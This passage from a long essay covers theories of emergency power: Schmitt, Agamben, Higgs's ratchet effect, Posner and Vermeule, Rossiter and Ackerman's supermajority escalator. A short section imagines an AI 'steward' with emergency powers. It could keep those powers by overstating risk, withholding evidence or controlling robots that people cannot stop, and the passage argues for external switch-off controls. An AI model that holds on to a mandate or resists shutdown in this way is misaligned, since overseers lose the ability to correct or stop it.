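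Schmitt also had an answer to time limits, lists of powers and mutual control. He argued that they would make the question of sovereignty "less significant" without eliminating it, because an emergency decree under such controls is not necessarily a true exception, which involves unlimited authority and the suspension of the entire legal order. This definition protects his theory only by excluding emergencies in which the controls work, so he has shown nothing about how those emergencies must end. Controls that make the question of sovereignty "less significant" may be enough to keep a mandate limited.

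Schmitt's best reply is that rules about who has the authority to decide also depend on a normal situation. A legislature can end an emergency only if its members can meet and the army will obey their vote. In a collapsing state, either condition might fail, and whoever commands the soldiers would decide. This limits what constitutional drafters can achieve, but it is a weaker point about how emergencies end than about how they begin. When an emergency is nearly over, deputies can travel again and have time to debate. If the legislature still cannot put its decision into effect, someone is usually preventing it.

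Another objection is that many well-functioning states seem to have no one who could suspend all law, whatever their constitutions provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is true of many Western democracies and that it is implausible that they therefore have no legal order. Schmitt would have to fall back on the claim that law loses its legitimate claim to obedience where no sovereign guarantees normal conditions, because the results of applying it become unpredictable. He would add that such a state may be unable to protect its people from enemies. That is partly a prediction about how divided governments perform in a crisis, and *Political Theology* does not test it.

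Brännström doubts that a people needs a supreme leader to defend itself. She accepts that a community must sometimes decide against a movement that threatens its way of life, but says it can do this through ordinary political struggle. It will fail only if too many people have stopped believing in the system, and in that case a leader could be overthrown too. She grants that some dangers leave no time for argument, but points out that Schmitt's theory is about who speaks for the community when its members disagree deeply, not about speed.

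She also finds that he uses the word "exception" in four senses: an atypical case, the setting aside of one rule in that case, the suspension of all rules, and the emergency that prompts the suspension. Courts routinely deal with atypical cases. If a town bans motor traffic from a street, someone can decide that an ambulance may use it, and the rest of the law stays in force. By moving from cases like this to the suspension of all rules, Schmitt makes unlimited authority look like a larger version of what any judge does.

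The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, one of Schmitt's leading critics, holds that legality can govern emergencies too. In his view, law includes principles as well as the rules legislators wrote beforehand. These principles, such as the duty of officials to justify their actions and accept review by an independent judge, apply even to measures nobody foresaw. A judge does not have to predict a new kind of attack to ask whether the police had grounds to detain a particular man. Schmitt thought that in a completely abnormal situation the ordinary courts would produce haphazard results and obstruct effective action. That may be true in some emergencies, but most leave at least some courts able to hear a case.

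These objections narrow Schmitt's claim. The law can give the three decisions to three different bodies, but the division works only to the extent that each body can get its own decision obeyed. Schmitt was right to look beyond a constitution's text and ask who would be obeyed.

### Schmitt and the Nazi regime

Schmitt had not supported the Nazis before 1933, but he offered them his services soon after Hitler took power and became known as the regime's "Crown Jurist". He took part in purging German law of what the Nazis called Jewish influence. In 1934 Hitler had political opponents killed without trial, and Schmitt defended the killings in an essay, *The Führer Protects the Law*, writing that "The Führer's deed was genuine jurisdiction" (quoted in Pandolfini, *Carl Schmitt (1888-1985)*). An SS newspaper attacked him as an opportunist in 1936, and he lost his influence but kept his professorship.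 He never held an academic post after the war and never repented.

Scholars disagree about how much this counts against the theory. Schwab, whom Schmitt helped with the translation, calls his compromises with the regime "truly shocking" but reads the Weimar writings as an attempt to save the republic. He points out that in 1932 Schmitt wanted to deny an equal chance of winning power to parties that meant to destroy the constitution. Schwab attributes the later collaboration to Schmitt's belief that one must support the legally constituted authority. Pandolfini thinks the collaboration was linked to the theory, because Schmitt had long praised decisions free of legal limits and thought a political community had to exclude its internal enemies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says there is little need to suppose a sharp break in 1933, since the earlier theory seems to imply that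 Hitler's rule was legitimate.

One can accept Schmitt's point that rules do not apply themselves without accepting his politics, and Kelsen's side still has to answer it. Schmitt's preference for a single decider is harder to separate from what he did later. In the 1934 essay, the same man declares the danger, orders the killings and judges them lawful, an arrangement Kelsen had warned against three years earlier.

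### A steward that measures its own danger

An AI steward that monitors threats, reports on them and acts against them would combine the same roles. Its makers might hope to avoid Schmitt's problem by replacing a vague instruction to stop when "order returns" with a precise one, such as to use its full powers only while the yearly chance of a civilization-ending plague is above one in a thousand. But the steward would still be the one estimating that chance. Even without lying, it could keep its full powers by mistakenly overestimating the risk or by counting more and more remote possibilities as part of it.

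Outsiders would also find its claims harder to check than a president's. If a president announced rioting in Berlin, members of the Reichstag could go and look. A steward might be the only one with access to most of the evidence, and might have good reason to withhold some of it, such as the recipe for a weapon. A few quiet years would not settle the matter either, just as days without killings have not settled it in El Salvador.

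Kelsen's principle suggests that one body should switch on the full system, the steward should operate it, and another body, with its own instruments and experts, should decide when to switch it off. A committee may be too slow when a released pathogen leaves only hours to respond, so there is reason to let the steward start the system on its own authority in some cases. The decision to stop can almost always wait a few days, so the need for speed doesn't justify leaving it to the steward. A more serious objection is that the separate body might know less than the steward and end the protection too early. It could reduce this risk by hearing the steward's evidence, as a court hears an expert witness, without having to accept the steward's conclusion.

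The separate body would also need the physical means to stop the system. A committee that could vote to end the mandate, but relied on the steward to carry out the vote, would be in a worse position than the Reichstag. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even Schmitt's sovereign cannot successfully suspend the law without the support of a large and powerful part of society. The human officers in Bostrom's surveillance system could refuse to continue once they believed the danger had passed. Goertzel's nanny would have robots, so people might not have that chance. Before turning it on, they would need to set up a working way to stop it.

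## Agamben: the exception as a normal way of governing

Schmitt thought of the exception as a temporary suspension of the law that ends when order returns. In *State of Exception* (published in Italian in 2003), the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben (2005) argues that emergency rule stopped being temporary and became a standard technique of government during the twentieth century, in democracies as well as dictatorships. A government can rule by decree for years, or hold prisoners under a special order, without declaring an emergency and while the constitution formally stays in force.

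If Agamben is right, many of the usual safeguards would not address the problem. A fixed term or a vote on renewal can limit an emergency that has an official beginning, but not a power that the government uses every day under another name.

### Law that is in force but protects nobody

Normally a valid law has force because officials apply it and courts enforce it. In his 2002 lecture *The state of emergency*, Agamben argues that in a state of exception the law remains valid but nobody can apply it, while orders that are not laws acquire the force of law. His extreme example is Nazi Germany. On 28 February 1933 Hitler's government issued a decree suspending the basic liberties in the Weimar constitution. It never revoked the decree, so Agamben counts the whole Third Reich as a state of exception that lasted twelve years. The constitution remained in place, but a person the police arrested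 in 1938 could not use its guarantees of liberty.

In his earlier book *Homo Sacer* (1995), Agamben calls this person's condition *bare life*. Christiaens (2021), in *Agamben's Theories of the State of Exception*, explains bare life as what remains when someone loses all legal and social standing but is still subject to the ruler's power. The ruler does not have to kill such people to show that they are at his mercy. Agamben sees the Nazi camps as the fullest case, but he thinks that liberal states also retain the possibility of reducing people to bare life.

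### Benjamin's eighth thesis and the break with Schmitt

The idea that the exception has become permanent comes from the German Jewish critic Walter Benjamin. He wrote his theses on the concept of history in 1940, the year he died while fleeing the Nazis. In the eighth, he argues that the tradition of the oppressed shows the present state of exception to be "not the exception but the rule". He then calls for a *real* state of exception, meaning a revolution, to help the struggle against fascism.

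Agamben uses the first half of this thesis against Schmitt. Schmitt was determined to keep the suspension of law within the law, and he did so by treating it as a temporary way of restoring the conditions in which rules can work. This requires the exception and the normal situation to be separate in time or place. If the exception never ends, it restores nothing, and Agamben concludes that its connection to law, which Benjamin wanted to break, is a fiction that covers plain violence.

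Schmitt and Agamben also use different Roman models. Schmitt's commissarial dictator held an office, with a task and a term. Agamben prefers the *iustitium*, a suspension of law that the Senate could proclaim when it thought the republic was in danger. It removed restrictions on existing magistrates, above all the ban on putting a citizen to death without a judgment by the people, but created no new office. A magistrate who killed someone during a iustitium was neither carrying out the law nor breaking it, and historians have asked whether a court could try him afterwards. That question arises only because a iustitium ended, so it is an odd model for a permanent exception.

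Agamben hopes that people will one day play with law as children play with disused objects, and so free themselves from it. He does not recommend remedies such as stronger courts or shorter terms, so his work is useful as a warning to anyone who wants to limit a mandate but offers little help in drafting one.

### From the state of siege to Guantánamo

Agamben starts his history in revolutionary France, where a decree of 1791 established the state of siege. By 1811 French law also recognized a "fictitious" or political state of siege, distinct from a military one. Napoleon III reserved the power to declare a state of siege for himself in 1852. A law of 1878 returned that power to parliament, except when the deputies were not in session, and limited its use to imminent danger from foreign war or armed insurrection.

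In August 1914 the French president put the whole country under a state of siege, and it lasted until October 1919. Parliament resumed work after six months, but many of the laws it passed simply handed its powers to the government. One of them, in 1918, let ministers regulate the production and trade of food by decree. Even neutral Switzerland gave its government unlimited power to take any measures its security required. Agamben thinks European democracies got used to legislation by decree in these years.

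After the war, governments claimed similar powers for economic reasons. The French parliament granted them for four months in 1924 to protect the franc, and Pierre Laval's government issued more than 500 decrees in 1935. The left called the practice fascist, but asked for full financial powers when it governed in 1937. In Germany, governments used Article 48 more than 250 times. They sometimes used it to imprison thousands of communists, and several times, particularly in October 1923, to deal with the collapse of the mark. From July 1930 the chancellor depended on the president instead of a parliamentary majority. Agamben believes that Hitler could probably not have taken power without almost three years of this. That is plausible, because the public and the civil service had grown used to government without parliament.

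The last example is the American response to the attacks of September 2001. The Patriot Act of October 2001 let the attorney general detain foreigners suspected of endangering national security, but he had to charge or expel them within seven days. On 13 November President Bush issued an order that allowed indefinite detention and trial by military commission. The Taliban fighters American forces captured in Afghanistan were then neither prisoners of war nor criminal defendants. Some American politicians described this much as Agamben did. MERIP's *The Guantanamo Black Hole* (2004) quotes Dennis Hastert, the speaker of the House of Representatives: "there are exceptions to the universal, and we are dealing with the exception here."

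### Emergencies that ended

Agamben picked these cases because they fit, so they cannot show how often emergency rule becomes permanent. Several do not fit well. The French state of siege ended in 1919, and the law of 1878 had made the power narrower than it was a generation earlier. Switzerland remained a democracy, although its government received vaguer powers in 1914 than the governments of the countries at war. This contradicts his claim that constitutional dictatorship, the use of emergency powers to protect a constitution, leads "inevitably" to a totalitarian regime.

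Agamben's history includes almost no short emergencies. IMHO Journal, a Marxist-humanist publication very hostile to him, points out that governments regularly declare emergencies for hurricanes, floods and earthquakes and usually lift them once the damage is under control. Agamben could reply that he means only emergencies in which people lose their legal standing, which doesn't happen in a flood. His thesis would then cover only some emergencies, and he would need to say which kinds tend to last.

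### Guantánamo as a place full of rules

Fleur Johns (2005), in *Guantánamo Bay and the Annihilation of the Exception*, disputes Agamben's reading of Guantánamo, the case he relies on most. She describes the prison as "a work of legal representation and classification", taken to an extreme. Officials sorted the prisoners into categories and followed procedures for holding and questioning them. In her view, this spared them the experience of deciding anything exceptional, because each could treat his part as applying a rule. She therefore doubts that insisting on more rules is the answer, and would rather have people throughout the legal system recognize when they are making a decision that no rule settles. *The Black Flag*, an essay published by the Australian art museum NGV, adds that the choice of Guantánamo and the label "unlawful combatant" followed older patterns in the base's colonial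 history.

Both descriptions can be partly true. Guards at Guantánamo had to follow many rules, but prisoners could enforce almost none of them. This fits Agamben's idea of law that is in force without protecting anyone, but not his statement that the detention was outside "all forms of legal control". Two Supreme Court rulings soon made that statement less accurate. In June 2004 the court ruled that American courts could hear the prisoners' challenges. In 2008 it ruled that the constitution guaranteed their right to bring them, though neither ruling closed the prison.

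Johns's reading is the more worrying for an AI steward. The steward's makers would probably give it detailed categories of threat and a procedure for each, and it might follow them exactly. Doing so would not help people it wrongly classified as dangerous unless they could appeal to someone with the power to overturn the classification.

### What talk of exception leaves out

Jef Huysmans (2008), in *The Jargon of Exception*, objects to the vocabulary that Schmitt and Agamben share. Schmitt sets law against a leader who can suspend it, and Agamben sets raw power against bare life. Both leave little room for society, with its many groups, its class and property interests, and the institutions through which people pursue them. Huysmans is less concerned that this misdescribes how governments work than that it may lead people to overlook the organizations that could oppose a sovereign, which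 democratic politics depends on.

Agamben's own history of emergency powers includes political fights over them. The French opposition fought the special powers of 1924 in a bitter debate. In June 1937 Léon Blum asked for emergency powers and did not get them, but his successor, Camille Chautemps, got them a few days later. Agamben concludes that every party had accepted government by decree, which seems right, but parties were still deciding which government could have the powers and for how long.

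IMHO Journal makes a similar complaint about the missing opponents, from the anti-slavery movement to the wartime resistance against the Nazis. It also argues that slaves, colonized peoples and many women lived without enforceable rights for centuries, so this condition is not a new norm. Benjamin meant something close to this when he appealed to the tradition of the oppressed. The argument counts against Agamben's claim that the change belongs to the twentieth century, because many people first gained enforceable rights in that century.

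### The pandemic columns

On 26 February 2020, as COVID-19 spread in northern Italy, Agamben wrote in the newspaper *Il Manifesto* that with terrorism exhausted as a reason for exceptional measures, "the invention of an epidemic can offer the ideal pretext" for extending them. *What are we going to do with Giorgio Agamben?* (Simone Anders, 2022) quotes this passage and one from a clarification of 17 March, in which Agamben claimed that more serious epidemics had never led anyone to declare a comparable emergency. Agamben thought people had grown so used to permanent crisis that they no longer noticed how their lives had shrunk to biological survival. He later described Italy's restrictions on unvaccinated people as ten times harsher than Mussolini's antisemitic laws of 1938, according to IMHO Journal, which called the comparison insulting and false.

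Agamben warned that the first decree, which covered any municipality with a single case of unknown origin, was vague enough to let the government extend the measures to every region. Italy was under a national lockdown within two weeks, as he had predicted. But the infection had spread too, and his theory that the epidemic was a pretext left him no way to take that into account. The state of emergency ended on 31 March 2022, which does not fit his idea of a permanent exception, although some of its powers could have survived in ordinary law.

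Critics disagreed about whether the columns discredited the earlier work. Benjamin Bratton argued that Agamben's position "was there all along", in an essay that asked when Agamben had become Alex Jones, the American conspiracy theorist. IMHO Journal also described the columns as the logical outcome of his theory. But they do not discredit the whole theory, because a government can keep emergency powers that it took in response to a real danger, as the American emergency over Iran shows. The columns do show that Agamben has no test for telling a justified emergency from a pretext. Defenders of a steward would say they need such a test, because their case depends on how great the danger is.

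Agamben's readers also changed sides. Geoff Shullenberger recalls in *The Crisis of the Crisis* (The New Atlantis, 2022) that left-leaning academics constantly used Agamben's work against the Bush administration but lost interest after Barack Obama's election, though Obama continued many of the same policies. In 2020 the left attacked Agamben, and right-wing opponents of lockdowns embraced him. Some American states then banned mask and vaccine mandates by executive order, a method much like the one they objected to. His readers seem to have noticed the exception mainly when their opponents were in charge.

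### What evidence could settle

Agamben answers the charge that he selected his cases by saying that he treats figures such as the camp as *paradigms*, single examples that make a wider set of phenomena intelligible. Christiaens reports that Agamben compares them to Indo-European, a language that linguists reconstruct from similarities among its descendants. But linguists also work out regular correspondences between sounds, and a newly deciphered language can prove them wrong. Agamben gives no comparable rule for deciding when two cases are alike. In *The exemplary exception*, Andrew Norris applies the theory to Agamben's own method, arguing that if an exception rests on a sovereign decision that no rule or reason can govern, and choosing a paradigm works the same way, then Agamben's choice of the camp is also such a decision, and readers can only submit to it or reject it.

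No data could refute this part of his work. *Agamben, Hegel, and the State of Exception* presents the exception as the hidden ground of liberal democracy, a condition that persists in the modern state whatever any particular government does. The end of an emergency therefore doesn't count against the thesis, because another remains possible. No French president has used the emergency powers in Article 16 of the constitution since 1961, which Agamben explains by saying that security has replaced declared emergencies as the normal technique of government. He thus takes disuse of the powers to support his thesis, as frequent use would have. He has become less sure of the idea himself, and said in a 2014 lecture that the paradigm of the state of exception was "not entirely adequate" for understanding present-day government.

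Agamben's explanation of Article 16 does include a claim that researchers can check, that exceptional powers become a normal way of governing. This happened in part in France after 2015, and a count of declared emergencies would miss it. To check the claim, researchers would need a list of emergencies that were not selected for their outcomes. They would then follow each power separately and record whether it lapsed, stayed in force or reappeared in a permanent statute. If most powers lapsed, Agamben would be wrong about normal government, even if he were right about Guantánamo.

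## The ratchet argument: why institutions keep what a crisis gives them

Agamben's thesis doesn't explain why officials would keep a power once the danger had passed. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economist Robert Higgs argues that government grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back, so it enters the next crisis larger than it entered the last. This is the *ratchet effect*, named after a toothed wheel with a catch that stops it from turning backwards. If Higgs is right, a mandate can outgrow its task even when everyone who holds it is honest.

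### The phases of a crisis

Higgs divides each episode into five stages: normal conditions, expansion, maturity, retrenchment, and a new normality. In the last stage the government is smaller than at the height of the crisis but larger than it would have been without one.

The Second World War shows the whole sequence. The American government started to mobilize at least a year and a half before Pearl Harbor. By April 1943 it controlled nearly all wages and prices, and it eventually seized dozens of plants to settle labour disputes. After the war it quickly dismantled much of this. But it kept factories it had paid for, a much more effective income tax and a large foreign aid programme, and in 1948 it passed a new conscription law.

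By the usual measures, such as federal spending as a share of the economy, the government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900. Higgs thinks these figures understate the change because they leave out the government's authority over economic decisions. A law that fixes prices may cost the treasury very little and still affect every shop in the country. This is a fair point, but including authority makes his theory harder to test because there is no agreed way to measure it.

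In his view, a crisis alone is not enough to expand government. In the depression of 1893 to 1896, unemployment reached 18 percent, and unemployed men marched on Washington to demand relief. President Grover Cleveland refused because he believed the Constitution left relief to local governments and private charity. He also resisted pressure for an income tax and abandoning the gold standard. The old limits on government held because Cleveland and his allies believed in them and elite opinion had not yet turned against them.

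By 1917 many intellectuals and business leaders had changed their minds, and the government ran much of the war economy. Many Americans credited this planning with helping to win the war. When the Depression came, President Franklin Roosevelt compared it to a war and used wartime agencies as models for new ones. By the end of the 1930s elites generally no longer questioned whether the federal government should intervene in the economy.

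Higgs considers these changed beliefs the most important thing a crisis leaves behind. In a later paper, *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009), he also lists agencies that keep operating, laws that stay in force and court decisions that become precedents. A precedent has no expiry date, so it can matter for a long time. A judge may uphold a measure only because the country is at war, but a government lawyer can cite the ruling in peacetime, and a later judge may pay more attention to the rule than to the wartime conditions that led to it.

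Higgs's account of beliefs is also the part of his argument most open to challenge. The change in beliefs that made the expansion of 1917 possible happened largely in peacetime, during the reforms of the Progressive Era. Ideas can evidently enlarge a government without a crisis, so some of the growth Higgs attributes to wars and depressions might have happened anyway. He also writes as a committed libertarian about a single country, and the growth he regrets includes old-age pensions, which most Americans would not want to give up.

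### Five reasons to keep a power

Higgs says that opportunists inside and outside government create the ratchet. Opportunists need not be cynical, and may have wanted a policy for years because they believe in it. The legal scholar Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, in *Terror Conflated?* (2008), observes that people in government who have already argued for more powers repeat those arguments in an emergency. This helps explain how officials had a first draft of the Patriot Act within a week of the attacks of September 2001. It explains why governments gain powers quickly, but at least five other mechanisms might explain why they keep them.

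Officials usually get more blame for a disaster they failed to stop than for a precaution nobody needed. Suppose a senator persuades her colleagues to repeal an anti-terrorism law, and a bomb goes off a week later. The repeal may have made no difference, but voters will connect the two events, and her opponents will say she "turned off the alarm system", a phrase from Austen Givens's *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2013). If she had left the law alone and no attack had come, nobody could have shown that the law was unnecessary. She and her successors therefore have good reason to leave it alone. The reasoning is weaker for a power that burdens everyone. People notice rationing and wage controls every day, and a politician who keeps them long after a war can expect to lose votes. This may be why the American wartime controls ended so quickly.

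Agencies also need budgets and tasks. If a government gives an agency more staff and money to deal with a danger, the agency would lose both, along with political support, if the old arrangements returned when the danger receded. Its managers therefore have a reason to argue that the danger remains. Legislators find it hard to contradict them, because the agency knows more about the subject than they do and may keep much of its evidence secret. The managers may believe what they say, since someone who reads reports of terrorist plots all day will probably come to think plots are more common than other people do.

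A government can easily reuse a capability it has already built. Singapore's police could ask for records from a contact-tracing system that already existed. In the United States, the War Finance Corporation lent to industry during the First World War and became the model for the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent to banks and businesses during the Depression. In 1940 Congress let the second corporation lend to producers of strategic materials or buy their shares. In each case officials faced an urgent problem, and adapting an existing body or copying an old one was faster than designing something new.

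The same thing can happen to a legal power. Givens points out that the Patriot Act, which Congress passed because of al-Qaeda, also helps the authorities to act against the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front. The FBI issued about 8,000 national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval, in 2000 and about 56,000 in 2004. That increase might mean only that the FBI was investigating more terrorists. A clearer case of expansion is the National Security Agency's collection of records of all calls by customers of the phone company Verizon, which newspapers revealed in 2013. The government relied on a section of the act about business records, and a secret court had accepted its interpretation. Jim Sensenbrenner, a congressman who was one of the act's authors, called this "an abuse of that law". Givens allows that Sensenbrenner may have had political motives.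 (Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.)

People outside government may also come to depend on a power. During the Second World War, a hundred firms received two thirds of American war business, and General Motors alone received 8 percent. Each firm had a lot to lose if military spending fell, while each taxpayer had little to gain, so the firms had a much stronger reason to organize. They became a powerful lobby, as Higgs describes, and many retired officers went to work in the defence industry. But the Soviet Union was also a real danger, which gave Washington another reason to keep buying weapons. The figures do not show how much the lobbying and the danger each contributed.

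Finally, an agency can lose its task, either by succeeding or for some other reason. It still has trained staff, offices and a reputation, and the easiest way to keep them is to find a similar problem to solve. The International Monetary Fund originally supported a system of fixed exchange rates, which began to collapse when the United States stopped converting dollars into gold in 1971. The fund then lent to countries hit by the oil crises, and its lending more than doubled in real terms between 1970 and 1975, according to *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The institute regards this as opportunism, but the fund was also responding to demand, since governments that could not pay for oil wanted the loans.

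All five mechanisms can affect people who believe they are doing their jobs well. They also reinforce one another. An agency that wants to keep its budget can remind a senator that she will be blamed if she cuts it and an attack follows, and its contractors can remind her of the jobs they provide in her state.

### Posner and Vermeule's objections

In *Accommodating emergencies* (2003), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that scholars have accepted the ratchet too easily. They defend the view that judges should let the executive do more in an emergency than in normal times. Civil libertarians object that each concession leaves the executive permanently stronger, so judges who consider only the present danger underestimate the harm.

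Posner and Vermeule answer that the theory lacks a mechanism that lets powers grow but stops them from shrinking again. Many accounts of the ratchet explain only the growth. If fear leads a legislature to grant a power, for example, a later legislature that is no longer afraid should be able to take it back. The theory also depends on people agreeing to emergency measures without foreseeing that they will last, which Posner and Vermeule find implausible. Legislators who knew that they could never recover a power could refuse to grant it, or grant less of it.

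Their alternative explanation for the growth of executive power is long-term change in technology and population. A country with railways, telephones and large cities may need more central government than a country of farms, even if it fights no wars. They also complain that ratchet theorists ignore opposite trends, such as the growth of individual rights, but they criticize the idea that emergencies produce a ratchet towards liberty too.

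Abraham Lincoln rejected a version of the ratchet argument during the American Civil War, when critics warned that his military arrests would permanently destroy civil liberties. He said he could not believe that Americans would lose jury trials and free speech in peacetime because of what the government did during the rebellion. He thought this was as unlikely as a sick man growing so fond of emetics, drugs that cause vomiting, that he kept taking them after he recovered. *Executive Action*, the Washington Examiner's review of Posner and Vermeule's book *Terror in the Balance* (2007), quotes the remark and adds that courts began to strike down the Bush administration's detention practices within five years of the September 2001 attacks.

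Lincoln's comparison suits some powers better than others. A patient wants to stop taking an emetic because he is the one who suffers. The people who suffer from military arrests usually don't decide whether the arrests continue, and most voters may hardly notice them.

Posner and Vermeule also deny that a lasting change must be bad. Calling what remains after a crisis a loss assumes that the balance before it was right. In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) list American reforms that emergencies brought about. The Civil War led to emancipation, the Depression to social security and labour regulation, and the First World War to votes for women. The need for workers in the Second World War brought women into industry, which greatly affected relations between the sexes. Posner and Vermeule think that emergencies can loosen an unjust status quo and make people pay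 more attention to the common good.

In a 2008 article, Vermeule applies similar reasoning to how much power executives gain. He accepts that they usually gain authority in an emergency, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. If a new kind of attack shows that the old powers were too weak, a permanent increase may correct that weakness.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats all government growth as harm, but it is in tension with the complaint about the missing mechanism. Higgs lists social security and the regulatory agencies of the 1930s among the things the Depression left behind, and Posner and Vermeule list them as benefits. Both sides agree that crises can create institutions that last for generations, and here they disagree mainly about whether to welcome them.

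The objection also does little to help someone who promises that a mandate will stay limited. Emancipation began as a war measure and a constitutional amendment made it permanent, an example of normalization that almost everyone now approves of. A steward that prevented plagues and then began preventing murder might also do a great deal of good, but it would no longer have the mandate its makers described when they asked the public to accept it.

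### The ratchet theorists' reply

Ní Aoláin reviewed *Terror in the Balance* and found its evidence too narrow. In it, Posner and Vermeule discuss six emergencies in American history and conclude that the constitution recovered well from them. She replies that research on the United States and other countries consistently finds that emergency powers persist and are "rarely, if ever," short-lived. She gives no count, and for much of this she cites a book she wrote with the legal scholar Oren Gross. Like Agamben's thesis, her statement is too broad if it includes floods and earthquakes.

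She is more persuasive about what happens inside a legal system. Officials and lawyers who work with exceptional rules use what they learn from them when they write and apply ordinary ones. Her example is the Defence of the Realm Act of 1914, which Britain exported to its colonies and which, she argues, influenced the modern executive and cabinet government. This influence is hard to prove, since a later government might have adopted similar methods without the act.

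The five mechanisms described above partly answer Posner and Vermeule's demand for a mechanism. Fear explains only why powers grow, but the unequal risk of blame also explains why they do not shrink, because it continues after the public has calmed down. Agencies and contractors defend powers that had no such defenders before the crisis. Repeal also requires a majority, so a law stays in place by default. Givens, who describes most of these causes, does not claim to have shown that they are strong, and he adds that a law may survive simply because it works.

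The mechanisms also weaken the argument about foresight. A legislator can know that a power will probably last and still vote for it, because she will take the blame for an attack next month, while the power will harm someone else in ten years, perhaps a foreigner without a vote. She may be acting rationally, but her interests differ from those of the people the power affects.

Ní Aoláin agrees that American judges resisted the executive after 2001, but she takes this as evidence against deference. The Supreme Court ruled as it did on Guantánamo because it did not simply accept the government's position. Such rulings show that powers gained in a crisis can be cut back, but they are a poor reason to tell judges that they need not interfere.

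Higgs does not think government growth is inevitable. He has a slight hope that people will change their minds about the role of government, and in his 2009 paper he wants reformers to work on public opinion first. So a successful repeal would not refute him, especially if public opinion had changed beforehand.

### What each side predicts

Ratchet theorists expect something to remain after a danger recedes, such as an agency, a statute, a precedent or a habit of using the power, and they expect officials to build on it in the next crisis. Posner and Vermeule don't expect steady growth in executive power. They expect governments to make mistakes in emergencies, but they think some mistakes will leave the executive with too much power and others with too little, and that the basic constitutional order will recover. In their view, powers that survive will often survive because they are useful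 or because society has changed.

The mechanisms also imply that a power should be harder to end if it has its own agency and suppliers and affects only a few people than if it burdens everyone and nobody makes a living from it. If Posner and Vermeule are right, a power's survival should depend much more on how useful it still is than on who runs it or profits from it.

Timing provides another test. Growth caused by crises should come in jumps and be smaller in countries that avoided them. Growth caused by technology and population should continue through quiet years and appear even in countries that had no emergency. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a large welfare state, which suggests that war is not necessary for a big government. But Sweden did go through the Depression, so it does not show that crises are unnecessary.

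The most informative cases are those where the danger clearly ended, as when an enemy surrenders. While a danger continues, both supporters and critics of the ratchet argument expect a government to keep its powers. Its powers after the crisis should be compared with those it held before, and with those it would probably have acquired by then anyway. The height of a war is a poor baseline because almost any peacetime government looks restrained by comparison, and Higgs's theory also predicts this retreat.

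## Designs for keeping emergency power limited

Ratchet theorists argue that officials have lasting reasons to keep an emergency power. If so, someone else must be able to take it away. Writers who think this is possible disagree about who should do it. Some rely on rules that divide decisions about the power among institutions, others on the public's judgement of what officials did, and others on elections.

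### Rossiter's criteria

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter argued that a democracy in mortal danger has to concentrate power for a time. He used the history of Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States to derive eleven criteria for doing this without losing the constitution.

Three criteria apply to the start of an emergency regime. Nobody should set one up unless the survival of the state and its constitution depends on it, the people who will hold the power must not make that decision, and there must be a specific provision for ending the regime. While it lasts, officials should have a legal basis for what they do, interfere with rights and procedures no more than the crisis requires, and adopt no permanent measures. People from every group that supports the constitution should take part, and officials must answer for their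 actions. Finally, those who hold the power must not decide when the regime ends, it must not outlast the crisis, and the country should then return as fully as possible to its earlier condition.

Two of Rossiter's rules keep the decisions to start and stop emergency power away from whoever holds it, in line with Kelsen's principle that nobody should judge his own case. Most of the others describe how a conscientious government would behave. Rossiter appoints nobody to judge whether a government has gone beyond what the crisis required, so a government could go far beyond it while sincerely believing that it had not. His criteria depend on leaders who want to restore the old constitution, or on a legislature and courts that survive the emergency and are strong enough to insist on it.

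The most serious difficulty is that Rossiter's last criteria require a crisis that ends, and the threat of nuclear war has not ended. Rossiter saw this himself and expected that emergency powers might become the rule instead of the exception in the atomic age. His ban on permanent measures may also be too strict, since it would have counted against the emancipation of American slaves.

### Constitution or statute

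In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino observe that stable democracies had almost stopped using the emergency provisions in their constitutions. In a crisis, their governments instead asked the legislature to pass a law granting special powers, often for a limited time.

Under what Ferejohn and Pasquino call the constitutional model, a country has separate rules for normal times and emergencies, and someone must formally switch it from one to the other. Whoever holds the emergency powers may suspend rights but may not change the law permanently, because the purpose is to restore the previous order. Under the legislative model, there is only one set of rules, and the legislature responds to an emergency by passing an act that the courts can review and a later majority can repeal. El Salvador's monthly extensions follow the constitutional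 model, while the Patriot Act and Singapore's law on contact-tracing data follow the legislative one.

A statute suits a danger that has no clear beginning or end, such as terrorism, because legislators can adjust the powers as they learn more. But this works only if they keep reviewing the statute. Otherwise it stays in force by default, and after a few years it looks like any other law. Ferejohn and Pasquino recognize this risk of normalization. A declared emergency is harder to overlook, because people know from the declaration that something abnormal is happening and can ask when it will end.

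### Ackerman's rising majorities

The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, would keep emergency declarations but make each renewal harder than the last. He feared that each terrorist attack would lead to another repressive law, and that four or five attacks on the scale of those in September 2001 would devastate civil liberties by 2050. A short state of emergency would let the government calm the public and try to prevent a second attack without leaving permanent restrictions.

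The executive could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Each later renewal would last two months and need a larger majority: 60 percent, then 70, then 80 from that point on. Ackerman calls this the *supermajoritarian escalator*. In a chamber where all 100 members vote, it would work as follows:

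| Vote | When | Votes needed to continue | Opponents who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | after 1 or 2 weeks | 51 | 50 |
| First renewal | 2 or 3 months later | 60 | 41 |
| Second renewal | 2 months later | 70 | 31 |
| Third and later renewals | every 2 months | 80 | 21 |

Between six and eight months after an attack, 21 members could therefore end the emergency even if the other 79 wanted to keep it. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, Ackerman proposed that both houses of Congress would have to approve. In that case 21 senators could end an emergency that the whole House of Representatives supported. (He added that he had "no stake in these particular details".)

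A government might try to avoid the higher thresholds by letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one. Ackerman would therefore lower the threshold only gradually. If an emergency ended because it failed to win 80 percent, a new one would need 80 percent at first, with the requirement falling to 70 percent after two months and continuing to fall in steps after that.

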